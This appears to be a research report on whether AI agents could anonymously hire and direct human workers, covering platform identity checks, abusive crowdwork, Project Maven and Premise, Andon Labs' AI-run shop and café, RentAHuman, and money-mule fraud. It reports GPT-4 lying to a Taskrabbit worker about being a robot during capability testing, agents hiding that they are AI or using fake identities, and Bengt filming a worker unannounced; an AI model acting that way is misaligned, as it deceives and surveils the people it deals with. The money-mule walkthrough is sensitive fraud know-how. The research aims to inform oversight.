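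The large platforms generally ask more of workers than of clients. Taskrabbit checks workers' identities and, in the United States, their criminal records, while a client normally needs only an account and a payment card. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies and AI training, asks participants for an identity document and a photo of their face. Its clients must fund their accounts before a study can start. Upwork can require freelancers to prove who they are. It tells them whether it has verified a client's payment method, but this does not verify the client. Fiverr collects the buyer's money at the start of an order and holds it until the work is finished. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for crowdwork (small online tasks that clients give to many workers at once), workers see a client's account name, and the client can reject their work without paying for it.

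Upwork and Fiverr ban payments outside the platform. Platforms may also ask a client for more documents when something looks wrong, but they seldom publish what prompts these requests. Readers therefore can't tell from the rules alone how likely a client is to stay anonymous.

### Abusive jobs on Freelancer.com

Clients could once post jobs on Freelancer.com with almost no proof of identity. *Dirty Jobs* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) analyzed 842,199 jobs posted there over seven years. To verify a user's identity, the site required only a valid email address. Posting a job cost $5, which the site refunded once the client chose a worker, and users could both hire and work from the same account.

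The researchers read a random sample of 2,000 jobs and judged 65.4 percent legitimate and 29.2 percent "dirty". They could not tell what the remaining 5.4 percent were for. Dirty jobs included creating phone-verified accounts in bulk, solving CAPTCHAs, supplying fake followers and writing students' essays.

This category is much broader than fraud. Its largest group, 195 jobs, asked for articles and similar text meant to push websites up the search results, which many people would consider a nuisance rather than a crime. The share of seriously harmful jobs could therefore be well below 29 percent. But the researchers may also have missed some abusive jobs, because they counted 138 private jobs as legitimate even though they usually couldn't see what these involved.

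Few of these clients hid what they wanted. A worker who reads a request for a thousand phone-verified email accounts may not know who the client is, but can see that something is wrong.

The site removed some posts, but probably not many. Its job numbers ran to 1,015,634, but 173,435 of them had no job attached. The researchers assumed that these jobs had never existed or had been deleted, and users' complaints suggested that the site deleted only a few flagrant cases. Even if the site had deleted every missing job for abuse, nearly three in ten of the jobs it left up were dirty.

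To learn about prices, Motoyama and colleagues also posted 15 abusive jobs and received 228 bids. Only 47 bids were in line with market prices. Most of the rest were placeholders from bidders who sent their real price in a private message or left an email address to avoid the site's fee. Workers as well as clients can thus have a reason to take a job off the platform, which can then no longer track it.

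These figures describe one site between 2004 and 2011, so they are not an estimate of how much abuse gets through today.

### How platforms detect fraudulent posts

Software can search job descriptions for words that often appear in abusive posts. Motoyama and colleagues first used keywords to collect examples of each type of dirty job. They then scored every word in a post by a standard measure of how distinctive it is, which in its usual form is

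weight = *f* × log(*N* / *n*)

where *f* is how often the word appears in the post, *N* the number of posts and *n* the number of posts that contain the word. A word found in every post has a weight of zero, because log(1) is zero. "CAPTCHA" has a high weight in the few posts that mention it. A program called a support vector machine then learned from these weights how to separate abusive jobs from others. When the researchers ran their classifiers on the whole site, they found 72,912 jobs for search-engine content, 11,068 for social-network links and 6,249 for opening accounts. They acknowledged that some jobs had ended up in the wrong category.

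A related project at UC San Diego tried topic modeling, which groups posts by words that tend to occur together, without needing labeled examples. Its researchers considered this an "effective and largely automated" way to monitor abusive jobs. A person still has to decide which groups are abusive.

Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven screening rules on 303 RentAHuman posts. The rules flagged 52, of which the researchers counted 51 as abusive and one as harmless, but their breakdown by type of abuse includes only 35 abusive posts. They also tested the rules on the same posts they had studied when writing them, so the rules may do much worse on new posts, especially if clients choose their words more carefully.

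A detector's usefulness also depends on how common fraud is. If a detector caught 90 percent of bad posts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones, about 97 percent of the posts it flagged would be bad on a site like the old Freelancer.com, where 29.2 percent of jobs were dirty. If only one post in a thousand were bad, 100,000 posts would include 100 bad ones. The detector would catch 90 of them but also flag 999 honest posts, so about 11 in every 12 flagged posts would be honest. The platform would have to pay people to sort through them or put up with angry customers.

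Other signals can help, but they can also be wrong. A new account that posts dozens of jobs in an hour looks suspicious, but some honest new clients do need dozens of people. A card may be declined because it was stolen or because its owner has reached a spending limit. Workers can report problems that software doesn't detect, such as a client changing the job halfway through, but these reports usually come after somebody has started work.

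All these methods rely on signs of fraud. A client who pays on time for an innocent-looking photograph may show none of them, even if the photograph is part of a harmful plan.

### Turkopticon

Clients on Mechanical Turk, whom Amazon calls requesters, can rate and reject workers' output, but Amazon did not give workers an equivalent way to judge clients. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built software that added other workers' reviews to the pages where people looked for tasks. In their 2013 paper *Turkopticon*, they argued that systems like Mechanical Turk depend on keeping workers invisible, and described their software as an activist system that let workers publicize and evaluate their dealings with employers.

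Workers scored requesters on how well they communicated and how generously, fairly and promptly they paid. These scores reveal little about who a requester is. A hidden client that paid well and answered messages could earn excellent reviews, which might persuade other workers to trust it.

Reviewers could be hard to identify too. Silberman and Irani list harassment and requesters who reviewed themselves among the problems they faced in *Operating an employer reputation system*. In an interview on the website of the German trade union IG Metall, one of the people behind Turkopticon admitted that workers sometimes abused the ratings and that "we could do a better job" of stopping them. The same person said most of the employers they had talked to agreed that Mechanical Turk should have such a system. Amazon evidently knew about the project, since it bought turkopticon.com in 2009.

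Turkopticon later became a workers' organization. In *Turkopticon*, her history of the project up to 2024, Irani describes Sherry Stanley, the first Mechanical Turk worker to serve as the organization's lead organizer. Workers comparing their tasks may be a bigger problem for a hidden client than workers rating it.

### Project Maven

Lawful clients can stay hidden without deceiving the platform. Project Maven was a US Defense Department program to develop AI that would help Air Force analysts sort through drone video and choose targets. Google worked on the program, whose software needed images in which people had marked buildings, trees and other objects. According to The Intercept (2019), Google sent the images in October 2017 to the crowdwork company CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, and its workers marked the objects.

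Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed that these workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He said customers could choose to identify themselves, but "most of the time, it's kept anonymous." A former worker said people were usually told the reason for a task, for example that drawing boxes around a product would help machines recognize it, but not which company would receive the data. Another recalled that Figure Eight had named the client only in a handful of cases, typically academic studies.

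An identity check on the client would not have helped these workers. Figure Eight knew its customer was Google, and Google knew its own customer was the Defense Department. Even if Figure Eight had shown its workers Google's name, they would not have learned what the images were for. The explanation they usually got, that they were teaching a machine to recognize objects, was probably true but left out what the machine would do afterward.

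When Google's own staff learned of Project Maven, several resigned and many others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the work after the first phase. Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers, even though news of the project had come out earlier that year. Those workers, scattered across countries including Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, may not have minded, but they had no sure way to know whether they had worked on it.

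### Premise Data

Premise, the photo and survey app, dealt more directly with military customers. PetaPixel's *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military* (2021), which summarizes an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company had earned at least $5 million from military projects since 2017. Tasks that took a few minutes might pay 5 or 10 cents. The company's chief executive, Maury Blackman, denied that this was spying, arguing that anyone with a phone could collect the same information.

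Premise's terms gave workers some warning that a government might be involved. But the app did not tell them which client had ordered a task, according to the *Journal*'s report as excerpted in Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day*. One worker in Afghanistan, where a task typically paid about 25 cents, became uneasy when the app asked for photographs of Shiite mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had attacked several times. He thought the tasks might involve spying and did not take them.

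Other tasks could give workers much less information about their purpose. A Premise document described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops or cash machines, that would get people to move around while their phones gathered data in the background. In its 2019 pitch to a US special operations task force, the company had proposed covertly monitoring phone-mast and Wi-Fi signals across an area of 100 square kilometers. A worker on such a job could count every bus stop correctly without knowing that the client was really paying for the background data.

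Premise's *G-Cloud 12 Service Definition* (2020), an offer to British government buyers, advertised a "dynamically-taskable" network of more than two million people. Premise also kept its military work secret from some of the outsiders it dealt with. In 2019 it sued a former employee, Alex Pompe, accusing him of revealing this work to the Gates Foundation, another client. According to Jack Poulson, who writes about surveillance companies, Blackman confirmed in a court declaration in the case that Premise had military and intelligence clients. Blackman called their identities a "closely-guarded trade secret" and warned that disclosure could endanger people simply because they had the app on their phones.

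Blackman's warning is a serious argument for secrecy, but it also means workers could be taking a risk they had no way to judge. Premise had acknowledged in November 2021 that it knew of 25 arrests or detentions of its workers over the previous few years. It said every task was legal, promised to tell workers about a 24-hour help desk, and hired Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, to recommend safety measures.

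Premise's *Privacy Policy* (2024) requires workers who sign up for the company's digital wallet to provide photographs of themselves and a government identity document, proof of address and a tax number, partly to meet "Know Your Customer" requirements. It also states that Premise may pass workers' information to its clients for use "by them and their clients", but names neither. Premise signs contracts with its clients, so it presumably knows who they are, but it may not know everyone who eventually uses the data.

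### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives gig workers new rights to information, mostly about software rather than clients. Under its recitals, the clauses that explain a law's purpose, platforms should tell workers about automated systems that monitor them or influence their recruitment, assignments, pay and account status. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and discuss it with a person. The recitals do not include the client's name or purpose among the things workers should be told.

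The EU Platform Work Directive does not appear to oblige platforms to tell workers who the client is. The European Commission's summary of the law, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, doesn't mention such a duty. Nor does the list of platforms' obligations in The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), which covers employment status, automated management, human oversight, consultation with workers and reports to authorities.

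The Directive requires countries to presume that a worker is an employee where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The recitals add that whoever has an employer's obligations should be clearly identified. A worker whose claim succeeds could therefore know that the platform is their employer but still not know who the client is. Temporary agency workers have a stronger right, because EU law already requires their employer to tell them which company they are being sent to. The Directive keeps the agency rules for platforms that legally count as agencies. But agency workers normally work under the direction of the company that receives them, and someone who labels pictures at home would seldom do so.

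The Directive can cover crowdwork sites, wherever the company is based, if people do the work in the EU. It does not cover sites that only display advertisements and play no other part in organizing the work, so a client who recruits through an online noticeboard may avoid it.

Many workers will have to wait even for the rights the Directive does contain. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, on the Hungarian news site 444, that four countries had met the deadline.

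### A test of anonymous clients

An audit could measure how often clients can hire workers without revealing who they are. Researchers would open client accounts on several platforms, with approval from an ethics board and the platforms' senior managers but without warning the staff who screen clients. They would randomly vary one thing at a time, such as whether the client offers an identity document or a company record. They would use each account to post harmless jobs and would pay the workers in full. The researchers would record whether the platform stopped each account and, if so, whether it did so at sign-up, at posting, at payment or after a worker complained.

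The 15 jobs that Motoyama and colleagues posted are a useful precedent because an ethics office reviewed their methods and they consulted major brands before buying anything. But 15 accounts would be too few to measure how well a platform checks its clients. If a platform stopped none of the 15, it could still be stopping up to 18 percent of such clients, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it stopped none of 100, that upper limit would fall to about 3 percent.

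A client whose account has been approved might still be identified later, so the auditors should also ask the platform, after each job, who ordered it and what it was for. Since they would know the right answers, they could count how often the platform correctly named the person behind the account and how often it knew the purpose. A platform might often identify the client without knowing what the work was for.

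The audit would still not show how many real clients are hiding. To find out, an independent investigator with legal access to the records would have to take a random sample of ordinary completed jobs and trace each one to the person or organization that wanted it done. The investigator would need to look beyond the first company, because at Figure Eight a search that stopped there would have found only Google.

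## Whether AI systems can act as employers today

AI systems have already found, instructed and paid human workers. But in the best-documented cases, a person or company gave the AI system accounts, money and often a legal identity, then watched what it did. These cases are better evidence about whether an AI system can manage people than about whether it could do so in secret.

### GPT-4 and the Taskrabbit worker

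The first widely discussed case dates from 2023. ARC Evals, a research group that later became METR, was testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. OpenAI's safety report on the model included an excerpt in which GPT-4 lied to a Taskrabbit worker. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later described the whole exchange, including how much the researchers had helped.

Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a Taskrabbit account, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked according to its output and described the screen to it in text.

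GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and planned to pass it to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher deleted this plan and added a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot of the CAPTCHA, and the worker solved it. When another CAPTCHA appeared, the worker asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved that CAPTCHA too, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip. But the CAPTCHA had expired by then, plausibly because consulting a person took so long, and the researcher ended the test.

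This test is out of date as a measure of what AI systems can do. GPT-4 could not see the puzzles, work a browser or find its own way past the login page, while the agents in the trials below used browsers, phones and cameras themselves. The worker's behavior is still of interest, because they suspected the truth, asked about it, and carried on after being given a brief excuse. But they had little reason to ask further about a small job, and one person's reaction can't show how most workers would respond.

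### Bengt and the rooftop gym

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by giving them real money and real businesses to run. Its office agent, Bengt, had email, a phone number, a camera, internet access and no spending limit. But the founders said in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode, that they monitored it closely. In 2026 they bought gym equipment and told Bengt to get it assembled on the office roof.

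Bengt began with Taskrabbit, where it received eight refusals, according to ProgKids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)*, a coding school's retelling of the company's account. The team read the messages and found nothing suspicious. If workers normally accepted half of such requests, eight refusals in a row would happen only about once in 256 tries, so something probably put the workers off, possibly the job itself.

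Bengt then found a man named Vadim on Yelp, a site that lists local businesses. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera as he worked, paid him and left a good review. Andon Labs put the pay at ten times the minimum wage, which a client with less money could not offer for long.

Bengt did not tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching him, and Andon Labs has said it will make sure its agent discloses both next time. But Vadim had thought on the phone that Bengt sounded like a bot, found this funny and done the job anyway. When Andon Labs called him afterward, he had no complaints.

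An AI client may therefore have less need to pass as human than the GPT-4 episode suggests, at least when the job is obviously harmless, as it was for Vadim, who could see that he was building a gym. Nobody has tested the harder case, in which a worker realizes that the client is a machine but cannot tell what the work is for.

Bengt was less successful at finding useful work for people on its own. When the founders told it to make some money, it immediately joined Taskrabbit as both a client and a worker to look for a price difference it could profit from. When they asked it to train a face-recognition system on the office staff, it offered to buy one of the founders something from Amazon if he would stand in front of the camera. The offer was reasonable, but the founder knew it came from Bengt.

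### Luna's shop

Andon Labs gave a second agent, Luna, a longer job and far more support. Luna runs Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna told NBC News that it had signed the lease itself, but a human legally had to sign it in front of a notary, according to Claw Times's summary of the NBC report.

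Within five minutes, Luna had created profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, written a job description and published its advertisements, according to a company post quoted in The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans*. To verify the business, it uploaded the articles of incorporation, the papers that legally create a company. These came from the people behind the shop, and an AI system with no company behind it would have had no genuine papers to upload.

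Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered jobs to about half of those it called. Some received an offer after one conversation of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. In the end, it hired two people.

Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It reasoned that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". When one applicant apologized for not being able to see the interviewer's face because the camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

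Felix Johnson, one of the two people hired, found the job on Indeed. He told NBC News that he had been wary because Indeed usually had a lot of AI scams, and that the interview left him impressed and "a little jarred." He took the job knowing that his manager, Luna, was an AI. His hiring therefore shows that an AI system can recruit people openly, with a real shop and a real company to reassure them.

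Luna uses Slack, a workplace messaging app, to give the staff tasks, ask for photographs of the shop and change their shifts. It also hired painters for the interior through Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. But Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone at the shop and handles personnel matters. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the worker's pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The staff have therefore not had to trust Luna for their wages.

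Some of Luna's mistakes only cost money, such as ordering 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and putting 999 of them on the shop floor. Others bear directly on its ability to employ people. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu. This happened on Yelp according to The Next Web, but on Taskrabbit according to The Indian Express. The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. It also offered to visit an art supplier's studio, which it cannot do because it has no body.

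OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the attempt to hire in Afghanistan alongside false statements and surveillance of staff. A deceived worker might notice mistakes like the hiring attempt before noticing anything sinister. A client who offers to visit but never can, or who forgets who is working the next day, gives people reason to wonder who they are dealing with.

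Customers also had trouble. Two psychiatry researchers who visited in June found Luna offline, and the employee on duty was not authorized to take their money. They needed about two weeks of emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, and Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even.

It is hard to establish how much of this Luna does by itself. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and refers broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". The Next Web counters that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. The company benefits from the attention,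 and most of the evidence comes from its own staff and records. But it has also publicized failures that a company trying to sell AI managers would probably have kept quiet.

### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance rules itself. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). At that rate, an employee would reach a third late arrival after about four shifts, on average. Luna took far longer to act because the rules had dropped out of its working memory. The delay lasted weeks according to The Star and months according to The Next Web.

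During that time Luna gave the employee informal warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Even then, Luna suggested only a formal warning, and it recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have fired the employee much sooner.

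A small shop can survive a manager like this. A hidden employer would be in more difficulty if its plan depended on someone turning up to maintain a cooling system, and it would have nobody to remind it of its rules. Losing track of late arrivals may be fairly easy to fix, since ordinary software can count them and alert the manager after the third. Luna's failure to act on information it had could be harder to correct. Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, noticed something similar in an earlier agent, Claudius, which ran a small shop inside the offices of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They suspect that such models remain "helpful assistants" whatever role they are given, and so agree when someone asks for a favor.

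People at Anthropic took advantage of this. When Claudius held a vote to name a new AI chief executive, one of them convinced it that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, and it recorded about 164,000 votes. Another persuaded it that the vote was to choose the chief executive rather than to name one. He won the post and resigned the next day. Better models and tools later improved the shop's revenue, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found the agents worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Workers might easily fool such an employer into paying them for a job they had not done.

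### Mona's café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini model. The company signed the lease (lukaspetersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that Mona worked out that the café needed someone to make the coffee, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, and interviewed applicants by phone. Fortune reports that the agent also screened the résumés and made the job offers without help.

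An AI system can use some official services in Sweden without proof of identity. Mona, for example, obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for banking and many official services. Its first application included its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When a service requires BankID, a real person has to identify themselves.

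The baristas corrected many of Mona's mistakes. According to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". A hidden employer that split up the work among workers would lose much of this help.

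Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reported that the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Willison objects on ethical grounds, because the baristas had agreed to work in an experiment but the police officers and suppliers had not. Mona sent some suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it tried to undo an order. He thinks a person should approve any action by an agent that affects outsiders. Nobody would give that approval in a hidden operation, and repeated panicky emails could also draw attention to the client.

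### What happened on RentAHuman

RentAHuman was built for AI clients, so it should be the easiest place to observe them, but even its size is uncertain. According to Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, the site claimed more than 70,000 workers in its early days, when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job advertisements in February 2026, but Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303 when they downloaded every active public post on February 20. Those posts sought 12,049 workers in total, the same number the site was then giving as its total of advertisements, so it was probably counting openings rather than posts.

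Of the 303 posts, 99 (32.7 percent) came through software. Of these, 47 used the site's dedicated connection for AI models, and 52 used keys that let any program submit a job. The posts covered the marketplace's first two weeks, and 57.1 percent dated from launch week, when many clients were presumably trying out the site. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call their data a convenience sample. After launch week, the share of posts from software fell to 24.3 percent.

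People can also post through software, so a programmatic post does not necessarily come from an autonomous AI. The 32.7 percent figure is a minimum for automated posting, because a program can also fill in the ordinary web form.

Some posts look automated. Of consecutive posts submitted through software, 41.8 percent appeared less than a minute apart, compared with 16.7 percent of those submitted through the web form. One account posted 20 jobs under three names, including "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds. But a simple script without AI can also post quickly. Another account offered $90 for a designer to model a robot's outer shell, explaining "I need a body". An AI agent may have written this, or a person may have written it as a joke.

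Most of the work was also not physical. Mehta and Deshkumar report that 91.7 percent of posts allowed remote work. That would leave about 25 that did not, but they count only 14 on-site jobs, or 4.6 percent. Rentahuman has since described a wider range of physical jobs, such as photographing shops, picking up supplies and recording household chores to train robots, but it does not say how often workers completed them.

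Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. The $25 median is for all the posts, although the study's abstract presents it as the price of abusive work. More than a third of the jobs paid less than $10.

Clients seldom hired anyone. The study gives a fill rate of 0.8 percent, but elsewhere counts 295 filled places out of 12,049, which is 2.4 percent. It also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. The lower total matches the study's breakdown by type of client, and would mean an average of about 99 applications per post rather than 168. Even that average is misleading, because one post received 7,815 applications and the median was 29.

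The fill rate may leave out some completed work. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 posts marked "completed", 35 recorded no filled places, so other clients may have taken free work in the same way. It is harder to get physical errands done for free. Landes reports that 30 people applied to collect a package from a post office for $40, but the job remained undone. Semafor, citing *WIRED*, describes a success in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

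Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the posts they considered abusive into six classes:

| Type of job | Posts | Median pay | Most places in one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts in bulk | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Posing as someone else at work or in interviews | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
| Checking places, people or facts | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Following or promoting social media accounts | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| Help with one-time security codes | 1 | $60 | 1 |
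| Signing up through referral links | 5 | $4 | 50 |

These add up to 35 posts, but the screening rules supposedly caught 51. The study doesn't explain the difference. It may consist largely of low-paid mass jobs that fit none of the classes, since one rule, which looked for low pay and many places, accounts for 34 of the 51.

The figure for how well the two researchers agreed is doubtful too. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

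κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the researchers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.86 for deciding whether a post was abusive, but it also reports 24 disagreements in 303 posts, which makes *p*ₒ about 0.92. If each researcher had labeled 51 posts as abusive, *p*ₑ and kappa would both be about 0.72, which is still fair agreement but lower than the reported 0.86.

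The largest class is also very broad. It includes the cold Pepsi delivery in Barcelona and seven posts asking people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. An attacker could use the same method to find out when a building is empty, but these posts are weak evidence that anyone was doing so. The clearest abuse, such as opening accounts in bulk or impersonating an engineer in job interviews, mostly came through the web form, where the client is at least as likely to be a human as an AI.

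### AI clients on Upwork

Small numbers of AI agents try to hire people on Upwork, an ordinary freelance platform, according to its chief executive, Hayden Brown. She told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, that the agents try to create accounts and post jobs they cannot do themselves. Asked whether they succeed in hiring anyone, she said they were "not very good at it today" because they did not understand the work well enough.

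This supports the doubts about describing work to strangers. An agent that cannot do a job may also be bad at explaining it, and the missing details may be why it needs help. Upwork's own experiments in 2025 also showed the benefit of human judgment. Agents completed few jobs alone, but completion rates rose by 70 percent or more when a freelancer worked with them. Brown has a commercial reason to stress this benefit, since Upwork plans to sell pairings of agents and freelancers to its customers.

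Her remarks also describe only the agents that Upwork recognized. An agent that wrote a clear advertisement from a human customer's account might look like any other client, so the ones she noticed may have been those that wrote the worst advertisements. She spoke in March 2026, before Luna's shop and Mona's café opened. Both agents wrote advertisements that attracted suitable staff, but shop assistant and barista are familiar jobs, and the agents had plenty of existing advertisements to imitate.

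### False identities outside the laboratory

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that AI agents had used fake identities in dealing with a real software maintainer. A maintainer looks after a program that other people use and decides which changes to accept. A hidden employer might also need to pose as a believable person when dealing with strangers. GPT-4 used a name researchers had given it, and Luna and Mona recruited for a real company.

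But deceiving a maintainer is different from employing one. An employer has to keep up the same identity while it explains the work, pays for it and deals with whatever goes wrong. The incident weakens the assumption that agents will be honest about who they are, but it provides little evidence about how long a worker would keep believing them.

### A trial without a human sponsor

None of these cases shows an AI system starting with no human sponsor and keeping people at work. A supervised trial could test whether one can. Researchers would give an agent a budget but no person's name, company papers or bank account, and ask it to get a series of harmless physical jobs done. The jobs could start with a single delivery, then a repair that needs two visits, and then work that needs a small team to return every day for a month.

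The agent might try to open accounts under a false name, which the researchers could not allow at a real bank or on a real platform. To measure whether it could get past the checks, they could instead send it to copies of the sign-up pages and have experienced compliance staff judge its applications as they would real ones. If the staff approved an application, the researchers would release the money and let the agent begin hiring.

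Willison's objection about people who never agreed to take part would apply here too. The researchers could instead recruit workers who agree to receive some jobs from an undisclosed client over the following six months, mixed in with their ordinary work. The workers would not know which jobs belonged to the trial, and the researchers would guarantee their pay. The results would still need to be read with some caution, since these workers may be more alert than usual, or more relaxed because they know someone responsible is supervising the study.

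The researchers would also need to stage problems. One worker, cooperating with them, could arrive late every day, another could send a faked photograph, and a supplier could deliver the wrong part. The researchers would record whether the agent noticed and what it did, without giving it the kind of reminder that Luna and GPT-4 received. They would also periodically ask workers who they thought the client was.

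Human managers should attempt the same jobs as the AI system, with the same budget and no more proof of identity. If both failed to open accounts, identity checks would be the main obstacle. If the humans kept their teams together and the AI system did not, the problem would be how the AI system managed its workers. If the AI system did as well as the humans for a month, anyone arguing that such labor is too short-lived to rely on would need evidence from longer or more skilled work than the trial covered.

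## Money mules and how long they last

An AI system with no human sponsor would have to direct people who knew little or nothing about it. Fraudsters have long faced the same problem with money mules, whom they recruit with fake jobs, instruct by phone and message, and often never meet. Banks can lose money when these schemes succeed, so they look for mules and keep records of those they find. As a result, money mules are better documented than most deceived workers.

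### From advertisement to frozen account

Suppose Dana answers an advertisement for a part-time "account manager" at a foreign firm. The interview is a ten-minute phone call, and the caller mainly wants to know whether she has a bank account. She signs an ordinary-looking contract and gives the firm her account number so that it can pay her. A few days later $5,000 arrives, supposedly from a customer. Her manager tells her to keep $400 as commission and wire the other $4,600 abroad that afternoon, which she does. A week later her card stops working because the bank has frozen her account. The $5,000 came from the account of someone whose password a thief had stolen, and the victim has complained.

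Dana's job title and the pressure to act quickly are typical. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, list "clearing agent", "account manager" and "secret shopper" among the jobs that mules believe they have taken, and describe urgency as a common theme. The thief needs Dana to wire the money abroad before a bank takes back the payment she received, because the bank usually cannot take back the wire.

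Real recruitment can be messier, as it was for Adam, one of six former mules whom Kingston, Cooper and colleagues interviewed for We Fight Fraud, a British anti-fraud organization. Adam lived in a damp caravan and needed about £500 for his car. He answered a social media post about making money quickly, and a caller told him a "proper" job was waiting. When Adam asked where the money came from, a middleman said that it came from offshore accounts and needed distributing, and that he had used his own accounts too often. The middleman then guided Adam through a loan application over a shared screen and moved the borrowed money away. When Adam disputed some of the payments, a gang member said he knew where Adam lived.

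Several of the others joined through friends, whose word replaced an interview. Simon had seen his friend Rich do it without trouble. An anonymous employer has no friends to vouch for it, although it could pay someone who has them.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose Dana had $200 of her own in the account before the job began. The table shows how much each party gains or loses under four outcomes.

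| | Before anyone notices | Bank reverses the payment and Dana repays | Bank reverses the payment and Dana cannot repay | Victim is a business with no right to a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$5,000 | $0 | $0 | −$4,400 |
| Dana | +$400 | −$4,600 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Banks | $0 | $0 | −$4,400 | $0 |
| Thief | +$4,600 | +$4,600 | +$4,600 | +$4,600 |

The thief keeps the same amount every time. Under a federal rule called Regulation E, an American consumer who promptly reports a theft like this can lose at most $50. Many banks waive even that, so the table treats the refund as complete. Florêncio and Herley conclude that the thief is really stealing from the mule. The victim's money only makes Dana's balance look large enough for her bank to let her send $4,600 abroad.

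In practice, Dana may have little money to take. Kingston and colleagues report that almost two-thirds of known British mules earn less than £22,000 a year. Florêncio and Herley guess that banks recover about 30 percent from mules, basing the figure on fraudulent checks.

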